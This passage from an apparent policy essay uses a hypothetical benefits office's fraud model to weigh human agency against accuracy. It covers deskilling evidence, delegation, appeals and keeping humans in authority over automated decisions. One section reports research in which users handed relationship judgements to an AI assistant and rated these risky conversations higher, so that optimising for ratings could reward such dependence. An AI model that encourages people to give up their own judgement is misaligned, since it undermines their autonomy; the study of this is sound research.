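One encouraging part of this case is that officials withdrew the model when it failed, even though they had spent several years and hundreds of thousands of euros on it. They could do so because they had tried it on a limited number of applications, measured the results and kept the old procedure available. But the Australian officials who ran Robodebt carried on for years after they had good reason to stop.

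The case is less encouraging about participation. The people who might have had to live with the model opposed it before the pilot, but the pilot went ahead anyway. The project ended mainly because of the city's own measurements. The council's criticism may have made officials more careful about what they measured, though this is hard to establish. If the model had met its targets, the city could have adopted it over the same objections. Technical improvements also could not satisfy people who objected to using an algorithm to look for fraud among applicants at all, because the consultation gave them no power over whether the project should exist.

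Green's review suggests that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify doing so, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. People who receive benefits could then influence the decision while rejecting the algorithm was still a realistic option. This is better than giving them a veto, which would go too far because other residents also have a legitimate interest in how the city spends its money, and a rule can be fair even if some people would vote against it.

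They would also need some power after the system starts. For example, the benefits office could let a claimants' panel trigger a temporary suspension by presenting evidence of a specific fault. If the panel produced 20 cases of duplicated wages, the office would have to keep paying everyone with a suspected duplicate until an independent caseworker had investigated. The panel could not abolish the income limit or protect people who no longer qualify, but it would not have to persuade the managers before payments were protected. That matters because, at 500 wrongful stops a year, about ten more people lose their payments to duplicated wages each week.

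## Testing whether these abilities last

A benefits office can pass every test when it launches its model and fail the same tests a few years later, even if its rules haven't changed. Payslips help the reviewer only while she knows how to read them, and claimants also depend on what caseworkers, advisers and lawyers know. People keep these abilities by using them, and they use them less when a model takes over most of their work. The assessor therefore has to repeat the tests and look at the trend.

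### How an ability fades

At first, the reviewer reads the payslips behind every stop, because she used to be a caseworker and does not yet trust the score. Most of the stops are right, so she starts reading closely only when something looks odd. She then gets less practice with unusual payslips and takes longer to tell a duplicated wage from back pay. As she becomes less sure of her judgement, she relies more on the score, which is how automation bias can grow. She notices fewer errors and, since nobody tells her about the ones she misses, concludes that the model has improved, which gives her another reason to read less.

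Suppose she caught 600 of the 1,000 wrongful stops in her first year but catches only 300 of 1,000 three years later. Then 700 wrongful stops remain instead of 400, so about six more people a week lose money they are entitled to. The cut-off, the guidance and her authority have not changed. If she still lifts 80 rightful stops, her override rate falls from 13.6 to 7.6 percent, and her managers could easily conclude that the model is making fewer mistakes.

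A better model can make this problem worse. With 20 stops a day and one in five of them wrong, she sees about four wrongful stops daily. If the supplier reduced errors to one in a hundred, she would see one a week. Claimants would be much better off, but she would get hardly any practice at finding mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in industrial plants in 1983.

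In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling from craft and technical work to moral judgement. Following Aristotle, Vallor argued that people learn to judge well by repeatedly making judgements in real situations. A technology that removes those situations can therefore weaken moral skill, much as a machine tool weakens manual skill. Vallor gives the example of robots caring for sick or elderly people, which could leave their families with less practice at caring. Vallor also thought technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed and used it with that aim.

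The reviewer also has to make moral judgments. Suppose the law lets her continue a payment if stopping it would cause serious hardship. A caseworker who met claimants every week learned to recognize hardship that nobody had written on a form, but a reviewer who sees only files may stop asking about it. The office would find this harder to detect than a missed duplicate, because no payslip would show the mistake.

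### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

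Beforehand, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so three months seems a short time for them to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when the software was off, which would be a change in behaviour more than a loss of knowledge.

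Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. This difference could be chance, but busier clinics or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as we would expect if those earlier results had been partly luck. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

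In a letter published under the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", because doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for growths might pay more attention to other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but they offer no evidence that the Polish doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant their study only to generate hypotheses.

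The main follow-up found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

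| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because these doctors would probably have improved over those months anyway, and some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

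Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss might therefore be real but temporary. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to a reviewer who uses a score every day, and the Norwegian result to an office that switches its model off.

Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes these results as reassuring, but notes that all the doctors worked at one centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

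*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. An assessor can therefore treat deskilling as a serious possibility, but she has to measure any decline in a benefits office directly, because she can't assume that a rate found in medicine applies there.

### People who never learn the skill

An office also loses ability when experienced staff leave and their replacements never acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this kind of loss among 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

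Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 percent gap. They were also not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they supervise a machine. The unaided programmers made more errors while working, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by fixing them.

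How participants used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

The experiment lasted about an hour, participants took the test immediately afterwards, and they did not need the library for their jobs. The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents that do the whole task, since users have to think even less.

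Other experiments found conflicting average effects but suggest a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mainly to those who asked for explanations, while those who used the assistant to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons between types of user have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's.

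At the benefits office, a new reviewer might therefore never become as good as the present one. If the software gives her a finished verdict from her first day, she can approve decisions to stop benefits for years without learning how to decide a claim. She might learn something from software that prompts her for her own view first or answers her questions about the rules.

### Handing over one's own judgement

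People also hand over decisions about their own lives, which bears more directly on Vallor's worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs or value judgements that were not really her own, or lead her to act in ways that did not fit her values.

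Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked the assistant whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted its verdict. Others had it write their messages to partners and relatives word for word. A few later told it they regretted sending one because it did not sound like them.

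Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than the average conversation. So a company that relied on ratings could make its assistant more popular while encouraging people to hand over more of their judgement. Among rated conversations, the risky kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the assistant, its users or the sort of person who leaves a rating had changed.

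The study cannot establish moral deskilling, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and could not follow anyone over time. They also deliberately measured what happened in a conversation, not what the person was still able to do. Someone who lets an assistant write a difficult message may still be able to write the next one alone. The findings show that some people rely on AI for moral judgements, which is an early step in the process Vallor describes. It is still unknown whether their judgement then gets worse.

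### Are lost skills always a loss?

For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to know what she values or to act on those values. They don't count it as disempowering when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation.

Yao (2026) accepts in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that many tasks and some skills become obsolete, but argues that the practice through which people learned them may still matter. Caseworkers at the benefits office don't need to add up wages by hand, since software does it faster. But those who did also learned what back pay looks like and which employers tend to report late. If the office drops the task, it has to teach caseworkers this another way.

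This suggests a narrower claim, that the skills worth keeping are those people need to check the system, contest its decisions or replace it. In easy cases, the claim gives sensible answers. Caseworkers can forget the codes on an old paper form, but some of them must remember how to compare a payslip with a wage record, and somebody outside the office, perhaps an adviser at a tenants' association, must know how to argue an appeal. The claim also explains why the same skill can matter to one person and not to another, as navigating by the stars matters to a ship's officer who might lose the satellite signal but not to a hiker.

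The claim is harder to apply when another machine can do the checking. A language model might compare payslips with wage records more accurately than any reviewer, without getting tired. The office could then let most reviewers lose that skill. It would still need a few people who could tell whether the checking model worked, or a fault shared by both models could go unnoticed. So the claim is a reason to preserve the office's ability to find out when it is wrong, but not the reviewer's present job.

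The claim is too narrow for decisions that are a person's own to make. A man who asks an assistant whether to leave his wife has no office to appeal to, and whether he could replace the assistant matters little. He needs to be able to judge his own marriage because it is his life. For automated decisions about someone else, though, the claim seems about right if "checking" includes moral judgements such as recognizing hardship.

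Yao argues that affected people, the professionals who help them and the wider public should share these capacities, and warns against leaving them all with a few experts. The test does not require each person to have every skill. But if only the office's staff can read the wage record, a claimant needs the office's help to contest its decision to stop her payments.

### Dependence on the model

An office can also become unable to manage without its model. If the experienced caseworkers have left, the city council can't end the contract without leaving claims undecided. The supplier could then raise its price or refuse to fix the duplicated wages, and the council would have little choice but to accept. In Pettit's terms, the office, and indirectly the claimants, would be subject to the supplier's will.

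Yao argues that this kind of loss builds on itself. Each task an office successfully hands over removes a chance to learn how to supervise such tasks, and the loss usually becomes apparent only when somebody has to explain, repair or refuse the system. An office that saves money by cutting its caseworkers should therefore weigh the savings against the lost ability to return to human casework.

### Unaided practice, planted errors and a tested fallback

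One safeguard is to have people do some of the work without the machine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. In the Polish study, however, the unaided detection rate fell even though doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies after the software arrived, or 47 percent, without it. If the fall was real, this much unaided work did not prevent it.

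Unaided practice may work better if people have to commit to a judgment and then learn whether it was right. The reviewer could record her own verdict from the payslips before the software shows her the score, and an independent caseworker could tell her each month which cases she got wrong. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors mention research suggesting that techniques that force people to think first might help. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of practice preserves skill over several years.

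The office already needs to plant errors to measure the reviewer's catch rate, and these can also give her practice, as long as she finds out afterwards which ones she missed. The evidence for this is indirect. Shen and Tamkin's unaided programmers met more errors and learned more, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors, so something else about working unaided could explain the difference. Planting errors makes most sense when real ones are rare. A reviewer who sees four wrongful stops a day already has enough errors to practise on and mainly needs to hear which ones she missed.

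The office should also plant enough test cases to notice a decline in time. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls by a fifth each year, from 60 percent to 48, then 38, then 31. With 100 wrongful test cases a year, the margin of error for the change between two years is about 14 percentage points, so the first year's fall of 12 points could be chance. After two years, the fall is 22 points and unlikely to be chance, but by then more than 200 extra people a year are losing their payments. With 400 test cases a year, the margin is about 7 points, so the office could detect the first year's fall.

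A tested fallback means that staff rehearse running the office without the model. Twice a year, caseworkers could decide 100 randomly chosen claims from start to finish, while an independent caseworker checks the results and someone records the time. If each claim takes 45 minutes and the office must review 20,000 a year, the work takes 15,000 hours, or ten caseworkers at 1,500 hours each. If the office employs only four who can do it, the council cannot withdraw the model quickly, even if the contract allows it.

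There is some evidence that people can go back. Amsterdam returned to its previous procedure when its fraud model failed, and the Norwegian endoscopists did about as well after losing the software as before. But Amsterdam's pilot lasted only three months, and the Norwegian doctors had used AI only for months, so we can't infer much from either case about an office where nobody has decided a claim unaided for five years. The rehearsal should include the newest caseworkers, who may never have decided one unaided.

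## Weighing agency against accuracy and other benefits

An assessor may find that the benefits office's model makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers would, but that claimants have more trouble getting those mistakes corrected. To weigh the two, she has to know why claimants' agency matters, because the reason determines how much accuracy is worth giving up to protect it.

Agency is useful partly because it helps correct mistakes. A claimant who can contest a decision may get an error fixed, and her complaint may reveal a fault that affects other people too. This benefit depends on how often the model is wrong, and would be very small if the model almost never were. Agency may also matter in itself. Nussbaum holds that the central capabilities are part of what makes a life fully human, and not just useful for getting other things. On that view, a claimant loses something if nobody will hear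 her objection, even when the decision against her was right.

### What people will pay to keep a decision

These reasons are hard to separate by watching what people do, because someone who refuses to hand over a decision may simply expect to make it better herself. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates them with an experiment that paired a "principal", who held the right to decide about a project, with an "agent", who could decide instead. Whoever decided chose an effort level and one of two versions of the project, which could pay the two players differently. More effort made success more likely but cost the decider more.

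The researchers asked the principal for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would let him decide. If his effort met her minimum, he decided, and otherwise she did. At exactly that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her.

Each choice amounts to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. Let C be the certain sum of money that she considers as good as the lottery she gets by deciding herself, D the equivalent sum for the lottery she gets if the agent decides, and V the value she puts on holding the decision right. Then:

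C + V = D, so V = D − C

Later in the experiment, the principals valued both lotteries without any reminder of where they came from. If they had cared only about the money, C and D would have been equal, but Bartling and colleagues found that D was 16.7 percent higher on average. A principal who valued her own lottery at 10 euros would typically keep the decision until the agent's was worth about 11.67 euros to her.

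Most participants put a positive value on the right to decide, and the result held in ten versions of the game. The value rose with the stakes. It was also higher when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, so people were not just protecting themselves from someone who wanted a different outcome. In experiments in France and Japan, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested whether the motive was a desire for power, for independence from others or for self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect.

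This is good evidence that many people care about making their own decisions, but it applies less well to the benefits office. The participants started with the right to decide, whereas a claimant never had the right to decide her own claim. She wants a fair hearing from someone else, and a preference for self-reliance may not extend to that. An experiment also cannot show that people are right to value control. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 16.7 percent figure to justify that many more wrongful stops in return for a better appeals process. The findings do count against a manager's assumption that claimants care only about the money.

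### A comparison of two offices

Suppose the city council has to choose between keeping the model and returning to caseworkers. The model wrongly stops 1,000 payments a year, and appeals correct 240 of these mistakes. The caseworkers would wrongly stop 1,400, but claimants could talk to the person who made the decision, and appeals would correct 700 of these mistakes.

| | Model | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
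| Wrongful stops | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Corrected on appeal | 240 | 700 |
| Left standing | 760 | 700 |

The caseworkers would leave 60 fewer mistakes standing but put 400 more people through a wrongful stop. To compare the totals, let c be the average harm from a mistake that the office later corrects, and u the average harm from one that it never corrects:

harm with the model = 240c + 760u

harm with caseworkers = 700c + 700u

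The caseworkers do less harm if 60u is greater than 460c, that is, if an uncorrected mistake is more than about 7.7 times as bad as a corrected one. If an appeal takes two months and an uncorrected mistake costs a claimant ten months of payments, the ratio is only 5, so the model does less harm. If an appeal takes a week and an uncorrected mistake costs six months of payments, the ratio is about 26, so the caseworkers do less harm.

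These ratios are valid only if harm grows steadily with time, which it does not if a claimant loses their home before winning an appeal. The assessor should find out how long appeals take in each office and what happens to people while they wait.

She also needs to know who bears the mistakes. If the model repeatedly stops the same casual workers' payments, a count of stops understates the effect on them. Wrongly continued payments matter too, since an office could avoid wrongful stops by never stopping anyone's payment.

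The causes of the mistakes also matter. If duplicated wage reports cause half of the model's wrongful stops, fixing the rule that handles those reports would leave 500. If appeals corrected the same share of these, 380 would stand, far fewer than under the caseworkers. The caseworkers' mistakes probably have many causes, such as tiredness and misread forms, so no single change would remove half of them.

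The council may not have to choose between these two offices. Appeals would need to correct 301 of the model's mistakes, up from 240, to leave fewer uncorrected than the caseworkers would. On the figures used earlier for appeals, free advisers could raise the number to 360, which would make the model better on both counts. A council that describes its choice as accuracy against agency may not have considered paying for advisers.

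So far the comparison has used only the instrumental reason for valuing agency. Suppose the two offices made the same number of mistakes and corrected them equally fast, but one corrected them because claimants appealed and the other because an internal audit found them. The harm would be equal, but if agency matters in itself, the office with appeals is still better because its claimants could act on their own behalf. Many of them would be happy to leave this to an auditor, though, so the advantage seems modest if claimants at the other office can appeal mistakes the audit misses, and is much larger if they cannot.

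### Software can be more consistent than officials

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that two caseworkers may decide identical claims differently, and that a month later neither may be able to explain why. Software can apply the same rule every time and keep a record of each step. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, observe that critics often blame technology for faults that occur in most large organizations, and that refusing to use helpful systems also harms society.

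*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. American agencies need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow the experts' work. The law therefore requires agencies to keep records and give reasons, but these have grown so long that they are hard to follow too. A recent revision of an air pollution standard took three years to change one number and produced a 200-page preamble. AI might let outsiders question such a record with little effort, by translating technical passages and picking out the assumptions that matter.

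Caputo attaches conditions to this. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule would require the same kind of public process as changing the rule openly. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its system properly. Under these conditions, the benefits office's supplier could not quietly change how the model adds up wages.

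Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, accept that consistency and easier inspection are real gains. They reply that these gains improve what a system does but do not settle who is responsible for it. A public decision needs someone who can be held responsible and sanctioned or removed, and software cannot fill that role. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that human operators behave differently because they know their actions can affect their own future. When an AI system makes a mistake, people respond to it, but the consequences do not reach the process that chose the action.

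This reply shows that a person must answer for the model, but not that a person must make every decision. Engin and colleagues do draw the stronger conclusion for what they call the non-delegable core, meaning decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They hold that a human must take part in making each of these decisions, however good the software is. Having written the rules is not enough, because the rules do not settle these cases.

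That seems right for a claimant who asks the office to continue her payment because stopping it would cause serious hardship. It is less convincing for adding up her wages, where the rule determines the answer and a named manager can take responsibility for errors. The office could have software add up the wages and a person decide about hardship. The argument from consistency therefore succeeds for the wage calculation, where claimants need a way to correct the figures more than they need a human to calculate them.

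### Educated people make more use of their rights

Rights to contest automated decisions tend to favour people with time, education and confidence. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, cites studies of online platforms which found that few people know much about the algorithms they encounter, and that awareness varies with social background. Awareness may well vary in the same way among claimants at a benefits office.

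Suppose half of the 1,000 people whose payments the model wrongly stops left school early. The early leavers win 60 of the 240 successful appeals, and the others win 180. That leaves 440 uncorrected mistakes among the early leavers and 320 among the others. Without appeals, the groups would be equal at 500 each, but this would help nobody, and 60 early leavers would lose payments that they now get back.

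The objection is stronger as an argument about how to spend money. If the same budget could instead cut the model's mistakes by 24 percent in both groups, 380 would remain in each, even with no appeals. The total would still be 760, but the mistakes would fall equally on both groups, and 240 people would avoid a wrongful stop altogether. An office should therefore not use its appeals process as an excuse for a carelessly built model, because the people least able to appeal would be left with more of the uncorrected mistakes.

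It still needs appeals for the remaining mistakes. It can make the results less unequal by paying for advisers and, when an appeal succeeds, correcting the same error for everyone affected.

### Control can be a burden

König mainly argues that control over an algorithm also burdens the user. A person who wants a news feed to serve her interests, for example, has to decide how much weight it should give to recent, popular or varied stories. To do that, she has to examine her habits and values and express them as settings. She ends up looking at herself much as the companies profiling her do. König also cites research in which even placebo controls made users more satisfied, so the effort may bring her nothing.

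König writes about services people choose to use, and explicitly excludes systems that assess them for credit or criminal justice. A claimant doesn't have to tune the benefits model, but she could face a similar burden if she had to monitor herself on the office's behalf, checking her wage record every month and keeping each payslip in case the office made a mistake.

People also differ in how much of this work they want. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, reports that participants who preferred an AI adviser mostly wanted to stay in control, although using an adviser took more mental effort than letting an AI negotiate for them. Those who preferred to delegate wanted to save that effort.

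Capability theorists can accommodate both groups, since they ask only that people have a power, not that they use it. In *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, Pettit distinguishes active from virtual control. Roughly, a person has virtual control if things go as she wants without her effort, and she could step in if they stopped doing so. The benefits office could give claimants virtual control by checking for duplicated wages itself and letting them see and correct their records. A claimant could then safely ignore her record. If ignoring it could cost her the rent, she has to check it, even if the office describes checking as a right.

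### Handing over a decision can be an exercise of agency

Sen distinguished control, which is making the choices oneself, from effective power. A person has effective power if things turn out as she would choose because she would choose it, even if someone else makes the choices. For example, someone who hires an accountant gives up some control over her taxes but may gain effective power over her finances.

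A claimant could gain power in the same way by asking a language-model agent to handle her appeal. It could request the payslip, fill in the form and meet the deadline, and she might have failed at any of these on her own. It would be perverse to insist that she do it all herself for the sake of her agency.

Many people are willing to delegate, even on moral questions. Hüholt (2026) found that participants were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a human. People may also delegate more readily when they can change their minds. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a price-setting experiment in which people relied on an algorithm significantly more when they could override it.

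Delegation preserves agency only under certain conditions, however. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five, which can be applied to the claimant's assistant:

- She has authorized it to handle the appeal, and can withdraw that permission.
- It has clear limits, so it cannot, for example, accept a settlement without asking her.
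- She can find out what it did and why.
- She can interrupt it or correct what it has done.
- She keeps enough understanding of her own case to supervise it.

The argument from willing delegation does not justify the office's model, because the office delegated to it and the claimants did not. Even if claimants consented through the city council they helped to elect, a claimant cannot withdraw that consent when her payment stops. The office may also find the delegation hard to revoke because of lost skills and money already spent, as *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns.

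### Human intervention can do harm

As models improve, people who intervene will more often be wrong. The reviewer with independent evidence reverses 60 percent of wrongful stops and 2 percent of rightful ones. With the present model, she corrects 600 mistakes and introduces 80 by continuing payments to people who no longer qualify. With a better model that made only 50 wrongful stops and the same 4,000 rightful ones, she would correct 30 mistakes and still introduce 80, even if her skills did not fade from lack of practice.

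Whether she does more harm than good depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let v be the harm of a wrongful stop divided by the harm of a wrongly continued payment. Her work reduces total harm if:

v × wrongful stops lifted > rightful stops lifted

With the better model, v has to be more than 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7. It may well be, since a family can lose its home over a wrongful stop, while the city can usually absorb an overpayment. But a reviewer who sees only the score and catches 10 percent of wrongful stops would correct 5 mistakes and introduce 80, so v would have to be more than 16, and the office would do better to give her other work.

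Recent experiments suggest that people are reluctant to give up decisions. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants delegate decisions to an AI agent and to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, so the researchers suspect that the reluctance comes more from a general wish to keep decisions than from distrust of AI. The European professionals who chose job and loan applicants also lost money by ignoring good advice. But across three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people weighed control against benefits differently depending on the context.

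These studies show people keeping decisions for themselves even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. The studies do not measure how much damage reviewers do in a public office.

The objection is a good reason to stop reviewing every case once review does more harm than good, but it is much weaker against appeals. A reviewer looks at every case, whether or not she has information the model lacked, while an appeal usually brings new evidence, such as a payslip. The claimant also has to persuade an official, who can check that evidence before deciding whether to overrule the model.

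Appeals would look wasteful with the better model, though. If wrongly stopped claimants appealed and won at the present rates, 15 of the 50 would appeal and 12 would win. Another 200 people might appeal without a good case, so the office would hear roughly 18 appeals for each one that succeeded. A manager would be tempted to abolish appeals, and the instrumental reason for keeping them would be fairly weak. The case for them would then depend much more on the value of being able to answer a decision against you, and on the risk that the model gets worse without anyone noticing.

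### The accountability-capability paradox

That temptation is an example of what Engin and colleagues call the accountability-capability paradox. *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), an earlier paper, also describes it. As a system performs better, people have more reason to rely on it and become less able to second-guess it, which undermines their authority over it.

At the benefits office, managers could reasonably give the reviewer less time as the model improved, and then decide not to replace caseworkers who left. They would still sign every decision and have the legal power to end the contract, but they could no longer judge whether they should. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs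 can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority.

Each step is sensible given the one before, so warning people to stay alert will not prevent the paradox. Engin and colleagues think better technology cannot resolve it either, and that institutions have to deliberately keep humans in authority. They reject having one AI system check another as a substitute for human authority, because that lengthens the chain without ending it in a person who is responsible.

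Robodebt, the Australian scheme they cite, is not a very good illustration. It used a crude average that government lawyers had already questioned, so officials were hardly deferring to a system too capable to second-guess. The case shows that institutions can give up human review for bad systems as well as good ones. Deference to expertise is also not new. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

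The paradox is also less severe where people can check the answer independently. Even if a model decides claims better than any caseworker, an auditor can still check a sample of its decisions against payslips, which show what the claimants earned. For a judgement about hardship, there may be no such evidence, and an auditor who disagrees with the model cannot easily show which of them is right. The office should be slowest to hand over these judgements, even if the model seems to make them well.

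When a language model does some of the checking, the chain of responsibility still ends with a named person, as long as that person decides which checks to run, tests them against known cases and answers for the result.

### A rule for deciding

The assessor can now separate losses of agency that an office may trade for benefits from those it may not. However accurate, fast or cheap a system is, the office should preserve:

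- each decision subject's real opportunity to find out which facts about her led to the decision
- her real opportunity to have someone independent reverse a serious mistake before it does lasting harm
- the power of an accountable person to suspend or withdraw the system, and a workable way to manage without it

A mistake is serious if it could push someone below the minimum in a basic capability, which is the concern behind London and Heidari's threshold condition. These three powers get special protection because people use them to defend everything else they have. They also provide a check on the promised benefits, since an office that nobody can challenge or suspend could keep claiming to be accurate long after it stopped being so.

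The office may accept other losses of agency in return for accuracy or other benefits if the people who bear those losses could reasonably endorse the exchange, no affordable change would avoid the loss, and the office can reverse the exchange later. For example, it could stop having caseworkers add up wages, no longer review every case, or take a week longer to decide appeals if payments continue in the meantime.

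No office can ensure that everyone who should appeal does, so the assessor should not fail an office just because a mistake went uncorrected. She should ask a sample of people with uncorrected mistakes what stopped them from appealing. If many of them met the same obstacle, such as a form available in only one language, and the office knew about it and could have removed it, they did not have a real opportunity to appeal. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, when waiting for a challenge would do more harm than the mistake. The office should then act, review the decision soon afterwards and compensate anyone it has wronged.

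By this rule, the council should not keep the model as it is, because 400 of the 1,000 people whose payments the model wrongly stops do not understand the notice. The council should keep the model if it also pays for a clear letter, advisers and continued payments during appeals. If it refuses to pay for these, it should return to the caseworkers, despite their 400 extra mistakes, provided that claimants can in practice get those mistakes reversed in time.

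Someone who judges institutions purely by results would reject the rule. If the model made only ten mistakes a year and the money spent on appeals could support a hundred more families, she would close the appeals office. The rule forbids closing it, and the hundred families would have a real complaint. The best answer is that a city should find the money elsewhere before it leaves anyone with no way to challenge a decision about her livelihood, but this will not persuade people who think agency matters only for its effects.

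Engin and colleagues would probably find the rule too permissive. They say welfare decisions can belong to the non-delegable core, but the rule lets software stop a payment without a human present, as long as the claimant can get a serious mistake reversed in time.

Watson and colleagues might also object, because they want the people affected to decide how much error to tolerate. Suppose most claimants voted to give up appeals in return for faster payments. Under the rule, the office would have to keep appeals anyway, to protect the few whose payments it would later stop by mistake. Those few could not have known when they voted that they would need an appeal.
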